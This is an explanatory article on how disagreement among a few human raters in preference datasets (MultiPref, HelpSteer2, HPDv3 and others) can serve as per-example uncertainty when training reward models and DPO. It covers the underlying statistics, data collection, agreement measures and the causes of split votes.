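# Using disagreement among a few human raters as per-example uncertainty in preference datasets

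## What a few votes on each pair add to a preference dataset

A preference dataset records human choices between outputs of a generative model, a program that writes text or draws pictures in response to a prompt. Each entry, called a preference pair, contains a prompt, two outputs, and a record of which output people thought was better. Developers use these datasets to tune a model after its main training so that it produces more of what people like. Comparisons became the usual data for this partly because people can often judge two answers more easily than an expert can write a good one.

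Many datasets have about three people, called raters, choose between the items in each pair. With three raters and no ties, the vote is either unanimous (3-0) or split (2-1). *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that split votes make up a substantial share of public datasets such as MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The publisher of a dataset can reduce the votes to a winner, or keep the counts and attach a confidence value to the pair, which is the probability that another rater from the same pool would side with the majority. A 3-0 vote is commonly taken to mean low uncertainty and a 2-1 vote high uncertainty. But three votes are a very small sample, and it is not obvious how much they can reveal about one pair or whether a generator trains better with the confidence value.

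### How preference pairs tune a generator

The older method uses a reward model, a second model that scores a single output. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. A neural network learned a score from their choices, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trained the agent to raise that score. OpenAI applied the method to its language model GPT-3, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. About 40 contractors first wrote model answers for GPT-3 to imitate. They then ranked four to nine outputs for each prompt, and each ranking yielded a set of pairs. A reward model learned from these pairs, and reinforcement learning tuned the generator to score well on it.

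To get from choices to scores, the method needs an assumption about how the two relate. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ for the outputs, and $r(x,y)$ for the score of an output. The preference probability $p$ is the share of the whole rater pool that would prefer $y_1$. Nobody observes $p$ directly; the votes only allow an estimate. The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, assumes that $p$ depends on nothing but the difference between the two scores:

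$$p = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give $p = 0.5$, a difference of 0.69 gives two thirds, and a difference of 2.2 gives 0.9. Adding the same amount to both scores leaves $p$ unchanged, so a score is meaningful only relative to another score for the same prompt.

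Let $y_w$ be the output that the dataset records as preferred and $y_l$ the rejected one. The margin is the difference $r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma(\text{margin})$ over the dataset. The reinforcement learning stage then trains the generator to maximize the reward model's score minus a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. Without the penalty, the generator could produce outputs unlike any that the raters compared, where the reward model's scores are unreliable.

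Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to drop the separate reward model. For any given score function, the generator that best trades score against drift has a known mathematical form: it takes the original generator's probability for each output and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. Turning that formula around gives the score in terms of the generator's own probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The extra term is the same for both outputs, so it cancels in the margin. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

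$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $D$ is the dataset, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over its pairs. The generator being trained has parameters $\theta$ and gives output $y$ probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for prompt $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the generator from before tuning, and $\beta > 0$ sets how strongly drift from it is penalized. The score $s_\theta(x,y)$ measures how much more probable an output has become since tuning began, and the difference inside $\sigma$ is again the margin.

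One training step on a pair raises the probability of the preferred output and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is scaled by a weight, $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, which is larger the worse the generator currently orders the two. At the start the generator and the reference model are identical, so the margin is 0 and the weight is 0.5. When the margin reaches 2.2, the weight is down to 0.1. The weight never reaches zero, so no finite margin minimizes the loss on a single pair. *VPO* (Cho, Park and Lee, 2024) gives this as one reason DPO often becomes unstable over several passes through the data.

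### One 2-1 vote, three treatments

Suppose the prompt is to explain inflation so that a twelve-year-old could follow. Output A is short and uses the price of ice cream as an example, while output B is longer and more exact. Two raters prefer A and one prefers B.

Under the majority rule, a pair on which two of three raters chose A gets a hard label, which names A as the only winner. Fang and colleagues describe this as the standard treatment of split votes in reward modelling. It keeps the pair in training and preserves the direction of the vote, but it discards the vote for B, so the pair looks the same as one on which all three raters chose A. DPO then applies the same loss to both pairs, pushing the margin between A and B to grow without limit.

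Cho and colleagues illustrate the loss with a post about cutting the sugar in recipes, to which four comments drew 101, 15, 14 and 9 votes. With hard labels, the comment with 15 votes beats the one with 14 in exactly the way that 101 beats 9. (Readers there voted for single comments and did not choose within pairs, so the counts are a rough substitute for a panel's verdict, but the arithmetic of the label is the same.)

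Majority labels also distort the probabilities that a model learns. The Bradley-Terry loss treats each label as the choice of one rater drawn at random from the pool. If two thirds of the pool prefer A, that rater picks A two times in three. The majority of three independent raters picks A with probability $p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of the pool that prefers A, which gives 74% when $p$ is two thirds. Over many such pairs, a reward model that fits majority labels well will predict a probability near 0.74, when the true share is 0.67. Majority voting makes the named winner more reliable, but it also makes the pool look more united than it is.

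A dataset with one rater per pair avoids this distortion but doesn't record disagreement between raters. Ouyang and colleagues had a single rater label most of their comparisons to save money. They list this as a limitation because several labels on the same comparison could have helped them find where raters disagree.

The cautious option is to drop the inflation pair and train only on pairs with unanimous votes. The remaining labels are cleaner, and no contested pair strongly influences the generator. But the developer loses the two votes for A and the one for B, and the training set no longer contains evidence that an ice-cream answer and a textbook answer can be close.

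Discarding every pair on which three raters split can remove a large share of a dataset. Raters in the study by Ouyang and colleagues agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so two raters disagreed on about 27% of comparisons. Three raters form three pairings, and in a 2-1 vote two of those pairings disagree. With no ties, split votes are therefore one and a half times as frequent as disagreements between two raters, so a developer with similar raters would discard about 41% of pairs.

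Excluding a pair because raters disagreed also differs from excluding it because a rater couldn't compare the two options. Christiano and colleagues dropped pairs of clips that a person marked as impossible to compare, but kept pairs that the person judged equally good and recorded half a win for each clip.

That record of half a win each is a soft label, which gives a probability of winning. For the inflation pair, the simplest soft label is each output's share of the votes, which is two thirds for A and one third for B. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) defines soft labels as estimates of the true preference probability and gives the average of several raters' votes as an example. A developer can recover the hard label by checking whether the vote share is above or below one half, but can't recover the vote share from the hard label.

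With a suitably modified loss, the label of two thirds also sets a finite best margin. The loss is lowest at a margin of about 0.69, where the model predicts two thirds, and rises if the margin grows further.

The soft label also loses information. It does not record how many people voted, or whether the third vote came from a slip of attention or a real taste for exactness. Fang and colleagues point out that under the Bradley-Terry model, disagreement can only show up as a smaller margin. A pair that everyone finds nearly equal can therefore end up with the same margin as a pair that divides the raters into two firm camps.

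### Disagreement in the pool and estimation error

If a second team showed the inflation pair to 300 raters, and 200 preferred A and 100 preferred B, the vote share would still be two thirds. But the two results would support quite different conclusions, because "uncertainty" here refers to two quantities.

Raters in the pool disagree more the closer $p$ is to one half. This disagreement depends on the raters and the two outputs, so collecting more votes measures it more accurately but doesn't reduce it. Estimation error is how far the estimate of $p$ may be from $p$ because few raters voted, and it shrinks as more votes are collected.

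If every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 was equally probable before any vote, and raters vote independently, then after a 2-1 vote $p$ lies between about 0.19 and 0.93 with 95% probability. There is a 31% chance that most of the pool prefers B and the majority label is therefore wrong. After a 200-100 vote, the 95% range narrows to between about 0.61 and 0.72, and the chance that most of the pool prefers B is negligible.

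The team with three hundred votes knows roughly how the pool is divided. A soft label of two thirds describes that division well, and asking another three hundred people would hardly change it. The team with three votes has learned little more than that most of the pool probably prefers A. Its 2-1 result could come from a pool that is divided two to one, or from one in which 95% prefer A, since three raters from such a pool split about one time in seven. In that second case, a target of two thirds holds the margin down on a pair that hardly anyone disputes.

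Adjusting the vote share for the number of votes helps, but the result still combines how evenly the raters split with how many of them voted. Cho and colleagues use a formula that moves the estimate toward one half when votes are few. In the setting they use for illustration, a 14-9 vote and a 2-1 vote both give a target of 0.6, although the first comes from 23 people and the second from three. Any single confidence value has this limit, so a developer who wants to treat a poorly measured pair differently from a divided one has to keep the vote counts.

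### Where the idea came from

Some dataset builders kept disagreement before preference tuning existed, but for decades most treated it as noise. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, describes two approaches to handling it. The first resolves the disagreement by taking a majority vote, estimating a single true label with a statistical model in the line of Dawid and Skene (1979), or filtering out the items on which people disagree. The second trains on the separate labels or on their distribution. Plank favours the second, arguing that several answers are often plausible and citing evidence that training only on high-agreement items can make a model worse. She also concedes that some disagreement is error, and that telling error from real variation remains an open problem.

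An early large demonstration came from image recognition. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues collected 511,400 judgments on 10,000 small photographs, about 51 per image, and trained eight kinds of neural network on the resulting distributions. Training on these instead of hard labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on familiar kinds of images and from 49.4% to 51.4% on the least familiar test set.

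Fifty-one judgments leave little estimation error, so the result may not hold for datasets with three votes. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, came closer to that by drawing as few as five votes per image from the same data. They scored how well a network's predicted probabilities matched the full distribution of human labels, with lower scores being better. Networks trained on soft labels from five votes scored 0.59, compared with 0.51 for soft labels from all the votes and 0.73 for majority labels from all the votes. The five-vote figure comes from a separate set of runs, and the measure favours training on distributions. Accuracy differed much less when all the votes were used, with soft labels reaching 86.9% and majority labels 85.7%.

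## Collecting and recording the votes

The meaning of a 2-1 vote depends on who voted, which answers they could give, and whether they decided alone. Dataset builders make these choices before collecting any votes and can rarely correct them afterwards.

### Who votes, and how many people see each pair

The choice of rater pool determines the preference probability $p$ that the votes estimate. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 16 experts with at least a master's degree compare long research reports, so the votes estimate the preferences of a small, highly educated group. MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs of chatbot answers, used 227 raters. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two ordinary crowdworkers judged each pair. If both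 experts choose one answer and both crowdworkers choose the other, the two groups may have different values of $p$, and the combined vote share of one half would not describe either group.

In HPDv3, a dataset of image comparisons, 89% of the raters were between 18 and 40. *HPSv3* presents their familiarity with current fashion as an advantage, but a confidence value computed from their votes mostly predicts what younger adults will like.

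Paid raters may also apply a different standard from the one the developer has in mind. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that early work on language models ran into this mismatch. Unanimous votes don't protect against it, since three raters who misread the instructions in the same way will agree. The builders of HPDv3 told raters to weigh detail, artistry and aesthetics together and to ignore image size. By contrast, *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications* (Broukhim, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the builders of the speech system Step-Audio deliberately left terms such as "naturalness" undefined. Open instructions let raters apply their own taste, but then raters may disagree only because they interpreted the question differently.

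To estimate disagreement, *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses only datasets with at least two independent judgments. If raters can't declare a tie, three is the smallest panel of more than one rater that always produces a majority. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) sets the minimum at four, because a lone dissent among three votes may be a wrong click. It cites an earlier estimate that two raters making random mistakes might be 100 times less likely than one rater doing so. Only 2,467 samples in the text dataset HelpSteer2 met this minimum. Even with four votes, a lone dissent is possible (3-1), and so is a tie (2-2).

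Dataset builders also have to decide which raters vote on the same example. Lv and colleagues rotated their experts across queries so that no whole block of the dataset reflected the habits of the same three raters.

### Ties, strength and independence

MultiPref allows ties, and raters who choose a winner mark it as slightly or significantly better. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) did not allow ties. Its raters compared two responses to a HelpSteer2 prompt and had to pick one as slightly better, better or much better, unless they judged that neither response was valid. Wang and colleagues wanted to stop raters from avoiding a choice and make them look harder for small differences.

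A forced choice makes raters vote even when they see no difference between two responses. If three such raters pick at random, they will split 2-1 three times in four and agree by chance once in four. A tie option would record their indifference directly. The strength scale recovers part of this information, because it distinguishes three slight preferences from a 2-1 split between strong ones.

Raters can also be given the option to skip. In *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024) asked three raters whether a single image matched its prompt, and let them answer good, bad or skip. An image needed two "good" votes to get the good label. For finer comparisons, Kim and colleagues averaged the three answers, counting a skip as 0.5.

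Some dataset builders ask raters to score each output and derive the preference from the difference in scores, which loses small preferences. Wang and colleagues had raters score both responses from 1 to 5 before choosing between them. When the two responses had the same helpfulness score, raters still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases.

All later calculations on vote counts assume that raters decide independently. Raters should not discuss a pair or see each other's votes, and the order of the outputs should be randomized separately for each rater. In Wang and colleagues' data, raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of comparisons and the first in 36.5%. The researchers suggest that stronger models may have produced more of the second responses, or that raters favoured what they had read last. Randomizing the order and recording it for each vote would make it possible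 to tell these explanations apart.

Showing all raters the outputs in the same order also makes unanimous votes more common than they should be. Suppose raters are evenly split between two outputs overall, but 70% choose whichever comes second. Three raters will be unanimous 37% of the time if they all see the same order, but 25% of the time if each gets a separate random order. The order effect Wang and colleagues found is much smaller and would hardly change the number of unanimous votes.

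Votes that a rater casts around the same time can also be correlated. The usual methods assume that each pair has a stable preference probability and that disagreement is noise around it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes changes in the rater's state as an alternative explanation for the labels, and notes that timestamps are often available. If a tired rater judges a hundred pairs at the end of a shift, those votes may share an error that counting the votes on any one pair would not reveal.

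### What the majority label leaves out

For the inflation pair from the previous section, a full record might look like this (the entries are invented):

| Rater | Background | Shown first | Choice | Strength | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Teacher | A | A | Clear | 48 |
| 31 | Teacher | B | A | Slight | 55 |
| 7 | Economist | B | B | Slight | 6 |

A majority label records only that A beat B. A full record might also show that the dissenter was the only economist among the raters, chose the output shown first, and spent six seconds on two texts that took the others most of a minute. The split could then reflect expertise, a bias toward the first output, or haste.

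MultiPref stores separate judgments of helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness with each vote, and Wang and colleagues collected written justifications. The HPDv3 records include response times, which ranged from 1.3 to 22.8 seconds across nine raters on one pair. Publishing one row per vote, with an anonymous rater number, lets others recompute every statistic and check individual raters.

Publishing only the winner of each pair discards about one vote in seven in the research-report dataset. The dataset has 5,651 pairs with three expert votes each. The votes were unanimous on 57.8% of the pairs, and one expert dissented on the other 2,385 or so. The final training records name a preferred and a rejected report for each query, but don't show which pairs had a dissenting vote.

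Filtering can remove disagreement even more thoroughly. Wang and colleagues code votes from −3 (first response much better) to 3 (second response much better), with no zero option. For each pair, they average the three most similar of up to five votes and round to a whole number. They drop the 10% of pairs whose three votes span more than two points and the 22% whose average rounds to zero.

Together, the two steps remove every pair whose three votes favor different responses. Votes on opposite sides are within two points of each other only if all three are −1 or 1, and their average is then a third of a point from zero, too close for the pair to be kept. Each of the 7,118 remaining pairs therefore looks unanimous, even where a fourth or fifth rater disagreed. For example, if four raters answer −2, 2, 2 and 3, the −2 is dropped and the dataset records a preference for the second response.

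The filter suits a developer who wants only clear winners, but the remaining votes can't give an accurate confidence value. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) also keeps the three most similar votes and excludes examples where the votes are widely spread, on the grounds that a wide spread suggests an overly subjective task or raters who missed something important. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later released the individual votes for MultiPref and HelpSteer2, with the support of the datasets' creators. Its version of HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, including high-disagreement pairs that the original release of about 10,000 left out.

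### How often raters agree

Zhang and colleagues call a pair "diverging" if raters chose different winners, unless every vote on it was a tie or a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. The definition excludes mild splits, so the share of pairs with any opposed votes can only be higher. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one rater who found it significantly better.

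The share of examples on which raters disagree depends on the size of the panel. If 80% of the rater pool prefers one output, a panel of three will disagree 48% of the time, a panel of four 59% and a panel of nine 87%. MultiPref has four raters per pair and HelpSteer2 has three to five, so part of any difference in disagreement between the datasets may come from panel size.

Pairwise agreement, the probability that two raters of the same pair chose the same output, doesn't have this problem. In the example it is 68% whatever the panel size. With three votes and no ties, it follows directly from the share of unanimous votes, $U$. All three pairings of raters agree in a unanimous vote and only one in a split vote, so

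$$\text{pairwise agreement} = U + \frac{1-U}{3} = \frac{1 + 2U}{3}.$$

For the research reports, $U = 0.578$ gives an agreement rate of 71.9%, while Lv and colleagues report 71.4%, a gap too large to be explained by rounding. They describe their protocol as "at least 3 experts" per comparison, so some pairs may have received extra votes, or they may have averaged over pairs of experts instead of over pairs of reports. They also write that experts disagree on roughly 29% of the pairs, but that is the rate for two experts, and panels of three disagreed on 42%.

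Two people who toss coins agree half the time, so 71.4% is less impressive than it looks. Kappa is a statistic that subtracts agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected if raters gave the same mix of answers at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With two equally common answers, $P_e$ is 0.5 and kappa is $2P_o - 1$, so an agreement of 71.4% gives 0.428, the value Lv and colleagues report. They use Fleiss' kappa, which calculates $P_e$ from all raters' answers combined. Cohen's kappa compares two raters at a time, using each rater's own mix of answers, and averages 0.412 in the same data.

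The mix of answers can change kappa a great deal. If a builder always shows the stronger model's output first and 80% of votes go to it, $P_e$ is 0.68, and the same 71.4% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.11. Showing the outputs in random order prevents this imbalance.

For datasets with ordered answers, researchers usually report a quadratic weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size. *HelpSteer2* (2024) uses it for scores from 0 to 4, so a disagreement between 0 and 4 counts 16 times as much as one between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues find kappas of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

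| Votes | Raters per pair | Kind of kappa | Kappa | Contested pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 4 | Weighted Cohen | 0.268 | 39% diverging |
| HelpSteer2, score differences | 3 to 5 | Weighted Cohen | 0.389 | 24% diverging |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, before filtering | 3 to 5 | Weighted Cohen | 0.489 | – |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, after filtering | 3 most similar | Weighted Cohen | 0.878 | None, by construction |
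| Research reports | 3 | Fleiss | 0.428 | 42.2% split |

The research-report experts do not necessarily agree more than MultiPref's raters, because the two kappas measure different things. The kappas of 0.489 for direct choices and 0.389 for score differences fit the view, which Broukhim and colleagues share, that people agree more when they compare than when they score, but the comparison is loose because the scales differ. Wang and colleagues take the rise from 0.489 to 0.878 after filtering as a sign of reliable data, but the filter raised kappa by deleting the raters' disagreements, without making the raters more consistent.

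Agreement also depends on which pairs the raters see. Lv and colleagues discarded weak reports and kept the two best for each query, which makes the choice between them harder. Kappa also differed by topic; it was 0.503 for law and regulation and 0.348 for the arts.

They treat 71.4% as a practical upper bound for any model trained on their labels, and conclude that their own system, with 65.7% accuracy, is close to the ceiling. But they score the system against majority labels, which are less noisy than one person's vote. If every pair divides the pool of raters 83 to 17, pairwise agreement is about 71.4%, but a model that always picks the pool's favourite matches the majority of three independent raters 92% of the time. If the pool is instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly divided on the rest, with the same agreement rate, that model matches the majority only 71.4% of the time. The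 real ceiling is somewhere between 71.4% and 92%, and can't be determined from the agreement rate alone.

Panels for images can be much larger. HPDv3 collected 9 to 19 votes for each comparison, set an agreement threshold of 0.9 and trained only on pairs with a confidence score of at least 0.95. The confidence score differs from the vote share. In one published example, eight of nine raters agreed and the score was 0.98. (Another example lists 19 of 19 raters as 94.7%, which is the share for 18 of 19.) This filter leaves the training data with few of the close votes that would show how people disagree.

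For music, Broukhim and colleagues cite 60% agreement among raters in the MusicRL project, compared with 75% for text summaries. If these are pairwise rates without ties, three raters would split on 60% of the music pairs and 37.5% of the summary pairs. If they chose at random, they would split on 75%. Longer clips may help, since raters in a speech-emotion study that compared segments of one, three and five seconds agreed more on the longer ones.

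### More votes per pair or more pairs

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) estimates the cost of an annotated pair at $0.10 to $0.70, for ten seconds to five minutes of work. At 40 cents a vote, a developer with $6,000 could collect one vote on each of 15,000 pairs, three on each of 5,000, or five on each of 3,000.

For any quantity that averages over pairs, such as how often one model's answers beat another's, spreading the votes is better. With $N$ votes in total and $k$ votes on each pair, the variance of the estimate is

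$$\frac{k\,\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}{N},$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of $p$ from pair to pair and $\sigma_w^2$ is the average of $p(1-p)$, the randomness of a single vote. The variance grows with $k$ because repeated votes on one pair add nothing about the other pairs. At the agreement rate of the research-report dataset, and with two models that win equally often, three votes per pair give 1.86 times the variance of one vote per pair for the same money.

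This calculation counts only the cost of votes. If preparing a pair costs $c$ times as much as one vote, the best number of votes per pair is $\sqrt{c\,\sigma_w^2/\sigma_b^2}$. With the same figures, three votes per pair are best when preparing a pair costs nearly seven times as much as a vote. That could happen when each output is a long report or an expensive video, but it is unlikely for short chatbot answers.

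*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) simulated repeated machine translation evaluations, each with a fixed number of ratings, to see how reliably they would rank systems in the same order. One rating on each of $n$ documents consistently gave more stable rankings than two ratings on each of $n/2$ documents. This result probably carries over in part to reward models, because they also learn general patterns from many pairs, but ranking a few systems is a much simpler task.

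Work on reward models has not settled whether a fixed labelling budget is better spent on more raters per pair or on more pairs. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) varied the accuracy of simulated raters at 40,000 labels, and separately varied the number of labels from 5,000 to 40,000. Bradley-Terry models beat models trained as classifiers when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, which gives some reason to pay for cleaner labels. But the paper does not compare the two ways of spending a fixed budget. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) fixes the labelling budget and studies which of the outputs for a prompt people should compare.

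More pairs are not always worth collecting. *Skywork-Reward-V2* found almost no gain from adding 12 million uncurated pairs to its starting set. This is a reason to be wary of poor data, but it doesn't show that three raters are better than one, because the paper's curation involved much more than extra votes.

A developer who needs only majority labels can save money by asking two raters first and calling a third only if they disagree. The third vote can't change the winner when the first two match. At 71.4% agreement this takes an average of 2.29 votes per pair, so 15,000 votes cover about 6,560 pairs instead of 5,000, with labels as reliable as those from three votes. However, the confidence value becomes less informative, because one in five of the pairs that stop at 2-0 would have become 2-1 with a third rater, and the two votes don't show which ones.

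The other way to save votes is to ask three raters about every pair and add two more only when the first three split. The extra votes go where the winner is least certain, and they correct splits that happened by chance. But a contested pair that came out 3-0 by chance gets no more votes, so that error goes undetected. A builder can measure it by also collecting more votes on a random sample of unanimous pairs. On 5,000 pairs with the same agreement rate, two more votes on every split pair add about 4,300 votes, and two more on a random tenth of the unanimous pairs add about 570.

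## Why raters split and what to do about it

The one rater who preferred the longer, more exact answer in the inflation pair may have clicked the wrong button, or seen no real difference and picked one because the form required a choice. The prompt asks for an explanation that a twelve-year-old could follow but doesn't say whether the child or a teacher will read it, so this rater may have pictured a different reader than the other two did. Or the rater may care more about exactness than they do, and would vote the same way next week. The vote is 2-1 in every case, but each case calls for a different response from the developer.

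### Four causes of the same vote

Asking people to repeat a comparison shows roughly how consistent their preferences are. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared chatbot answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, then repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first rated one answer much better and 58.6% when they had rated it slightly better.

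Two people with identical tastes who wavered this much would also agree on only 68% of pairs. A panel of three such people would split on 48%. The experts who compared research reports split on 42%. A split rate of that size therefore doesn't show on its own that raters want different things. (The 68% is a rough figure, since it comes from ten people and counts a later answer of "about the same" as a change.)

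Raters who change their scores are not always careless. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research to distinguish people who answer without having an opinion from people who form one on the spot and might form a different one next time. In PRISM, a dataset of rated chatbot conversations, one person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model; such an answer can seem either balanced or evasive. Raters who passed attention checks were also inconsistent.

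Raters also split more often when the outputs are close in quality. For *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) had ten people rank images from nine generators for each of 400 prompts. Raters agreed on 93.1% of comparisons between GLIDE and Stable Diffusion 2.0, which differed greatly in quality, but on only 65.2% between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0. If these are the rates at which two raters agree, a panel of three would split on about 10% of the first set of comparisons and 52% of the second. Those generators are out of date, but *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) finds a similar pattern with language models as judges, which agreed least when comparing answers from two sizes of the same model.

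When two image generators win equally often, raters may disagree because the pictures look alike and they are indifferent, or because the styles divide people. A tie option helps separate these cases. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people comparing research ideas gave the same answer 44% of the time and chose opposite sides only 10% of the time. In the remaining 46%, one saw a tie and the other did not. Without a tie option, some of these would have become opposed votes.

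When a prompt is underspecified, raters may agree about quality and still vote differently because they interpret the request differently. One HelpSteer2 prompt asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response describes itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other prints a command line and waits for input. Extra votes would show how many raters read the request each way, but not which response is better under either reading. Rating instructions can cause the same problem. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Asking these raters again wouldn't reveal the problem, because each could apply the same reading every time.

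Finally, people who understand a prompt the same way can still prefer different outputs. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Preferences Diverge*, showed 25 people two illustrations of a girl who used to be a cat. Eighteen preferred the left-hand image and seven the right-hand one. The pair comes from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of choices by users of a web application, which records the right-hand image as the winner. If the whole pool of raters is divided 18 to 7, a panel of three will split about 60% of the time, and about one panel in five will give the right-hand image a majority.

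### Ten causes in two text datasets

To find out which causes of disagreement are common, Zhang and colleagues randomly drew 100 pairs each from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 on which raters had chosen different winners. They used these pairs to develop a list of ten causes. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset, with more than one cause allowed per pair. Their kappas were 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when only identical sets of causes counted as agreement. On a measure that gives credit for overlapping sets, they scored 0.68 and 0.62.

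| Cause | What raters disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | Which reading to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Lists, headings or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Style, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much the reader already knows | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Refusing on grounds of harm | 16% | 0% |
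| Capabilities | Refusing because the model can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Two refusals | How to refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes in an output | 14% | 24% |

Each column adds up to about 160%, so a typical pair has one or two causes. The verbosity example is a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, with responses of 356 and 53 words. The aesthetic taste example is a recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky". MultiPref includes prompts from an Anthropic dataset of potentially harmful requests, which probably explains why disputes over refusals are so much more common there.

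Zhang and colleagues report that factors such as complexity, verbosity and underspecified prompts influence more than 75% of the disagreements. They conclude that most disagreements come from raters' individual preferences, not rater error, although disagreement is commonly assumed to be noise.

Their evidence supports a weaker claim. The "errors" category covers mistakes in the outputs, such as invented facts, and no category covers a rater's own mistakes. If a rater had clicked the wrong button on the necklace question, a coder would still have found a difference of 300 words and could have listed verbosity as the cause. To show that length makes raters split, the researchers would also have to code unanimous pairs and find that large differences in length are less common among them. Their sample also left out pairs on which every vote was a tie or a slight preference, where nearly equal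 quality is probably the most common cause of disagreement.

The sample is also small, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the percentages come from the 100 pairs or the 50. For verbosity in MultiPref, the true share would be between about 29% and 48% with 100 pairs, or between about 26% and 52% with 50. In either case, the gap between 14% and 24% for errors could be due to chance, but the gap between 20% and 0% for two refusals almost certainly isn't.

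The coding does show that most of these pairs contain a difference on which sensible people could disagree, so a developer can't assume that the dissenter was wrong. The written justifications that Wang and colleagues collected from their raters would allow a more direct test, because they record what raters thought when they voted.

### Dissent as noise and dissent as information

The practical case for treating dissent as noise is that contrary labels make training worse. Zhang, Liu and colleagues reversed some of the labels in Pick-a-Pic at random and tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the result with a version of DPO. They scored its images with ImageReward, a model that predicts human preferences. The score fell from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.05 with 10% of them reversed, 0.00 with 20% and −0.05 with 30%. They propose giving less weight to labels that appear to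 go against the majority, whether from mistakes or unusual taste. Pleasing the larger group is a reasonable aim for a developer who has to ship one generator with one default style.

Randomly reversing labels imitates raters' mistakes well but minority taste poorly. The researchers acknowledge that real minority labels depend on factors such as how hard a pair is to judge, whereas they spread their simulated ones evenly across the dataset. ImageReward also learned from human choices, so it could penalize a generator for serving a minority well.

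*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that the share of noisy labels approaches 50% in some public preference datasets. It uses Cleanlab, a program that flags labels to which a trained model assigns low probability. If nearly half the labels in a two-way choice were wrong, they would be barely more accurate than coin tosses. Cleanlab seems more likely to have flagged many close calls and minority tastes along with the mistakes.

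Plank prefers the word "variation" to "disagreement", because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be right. If some raters reliably want exact answers and others want simple ones, the developer can learn from a dissenting vote about users whom the majority label leaves out.

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how much of the variation in labels is error. Four people judged whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each label. At least a month later, the same four judged all the explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if the rater who gave it no longer accepted any of the explanations for it.

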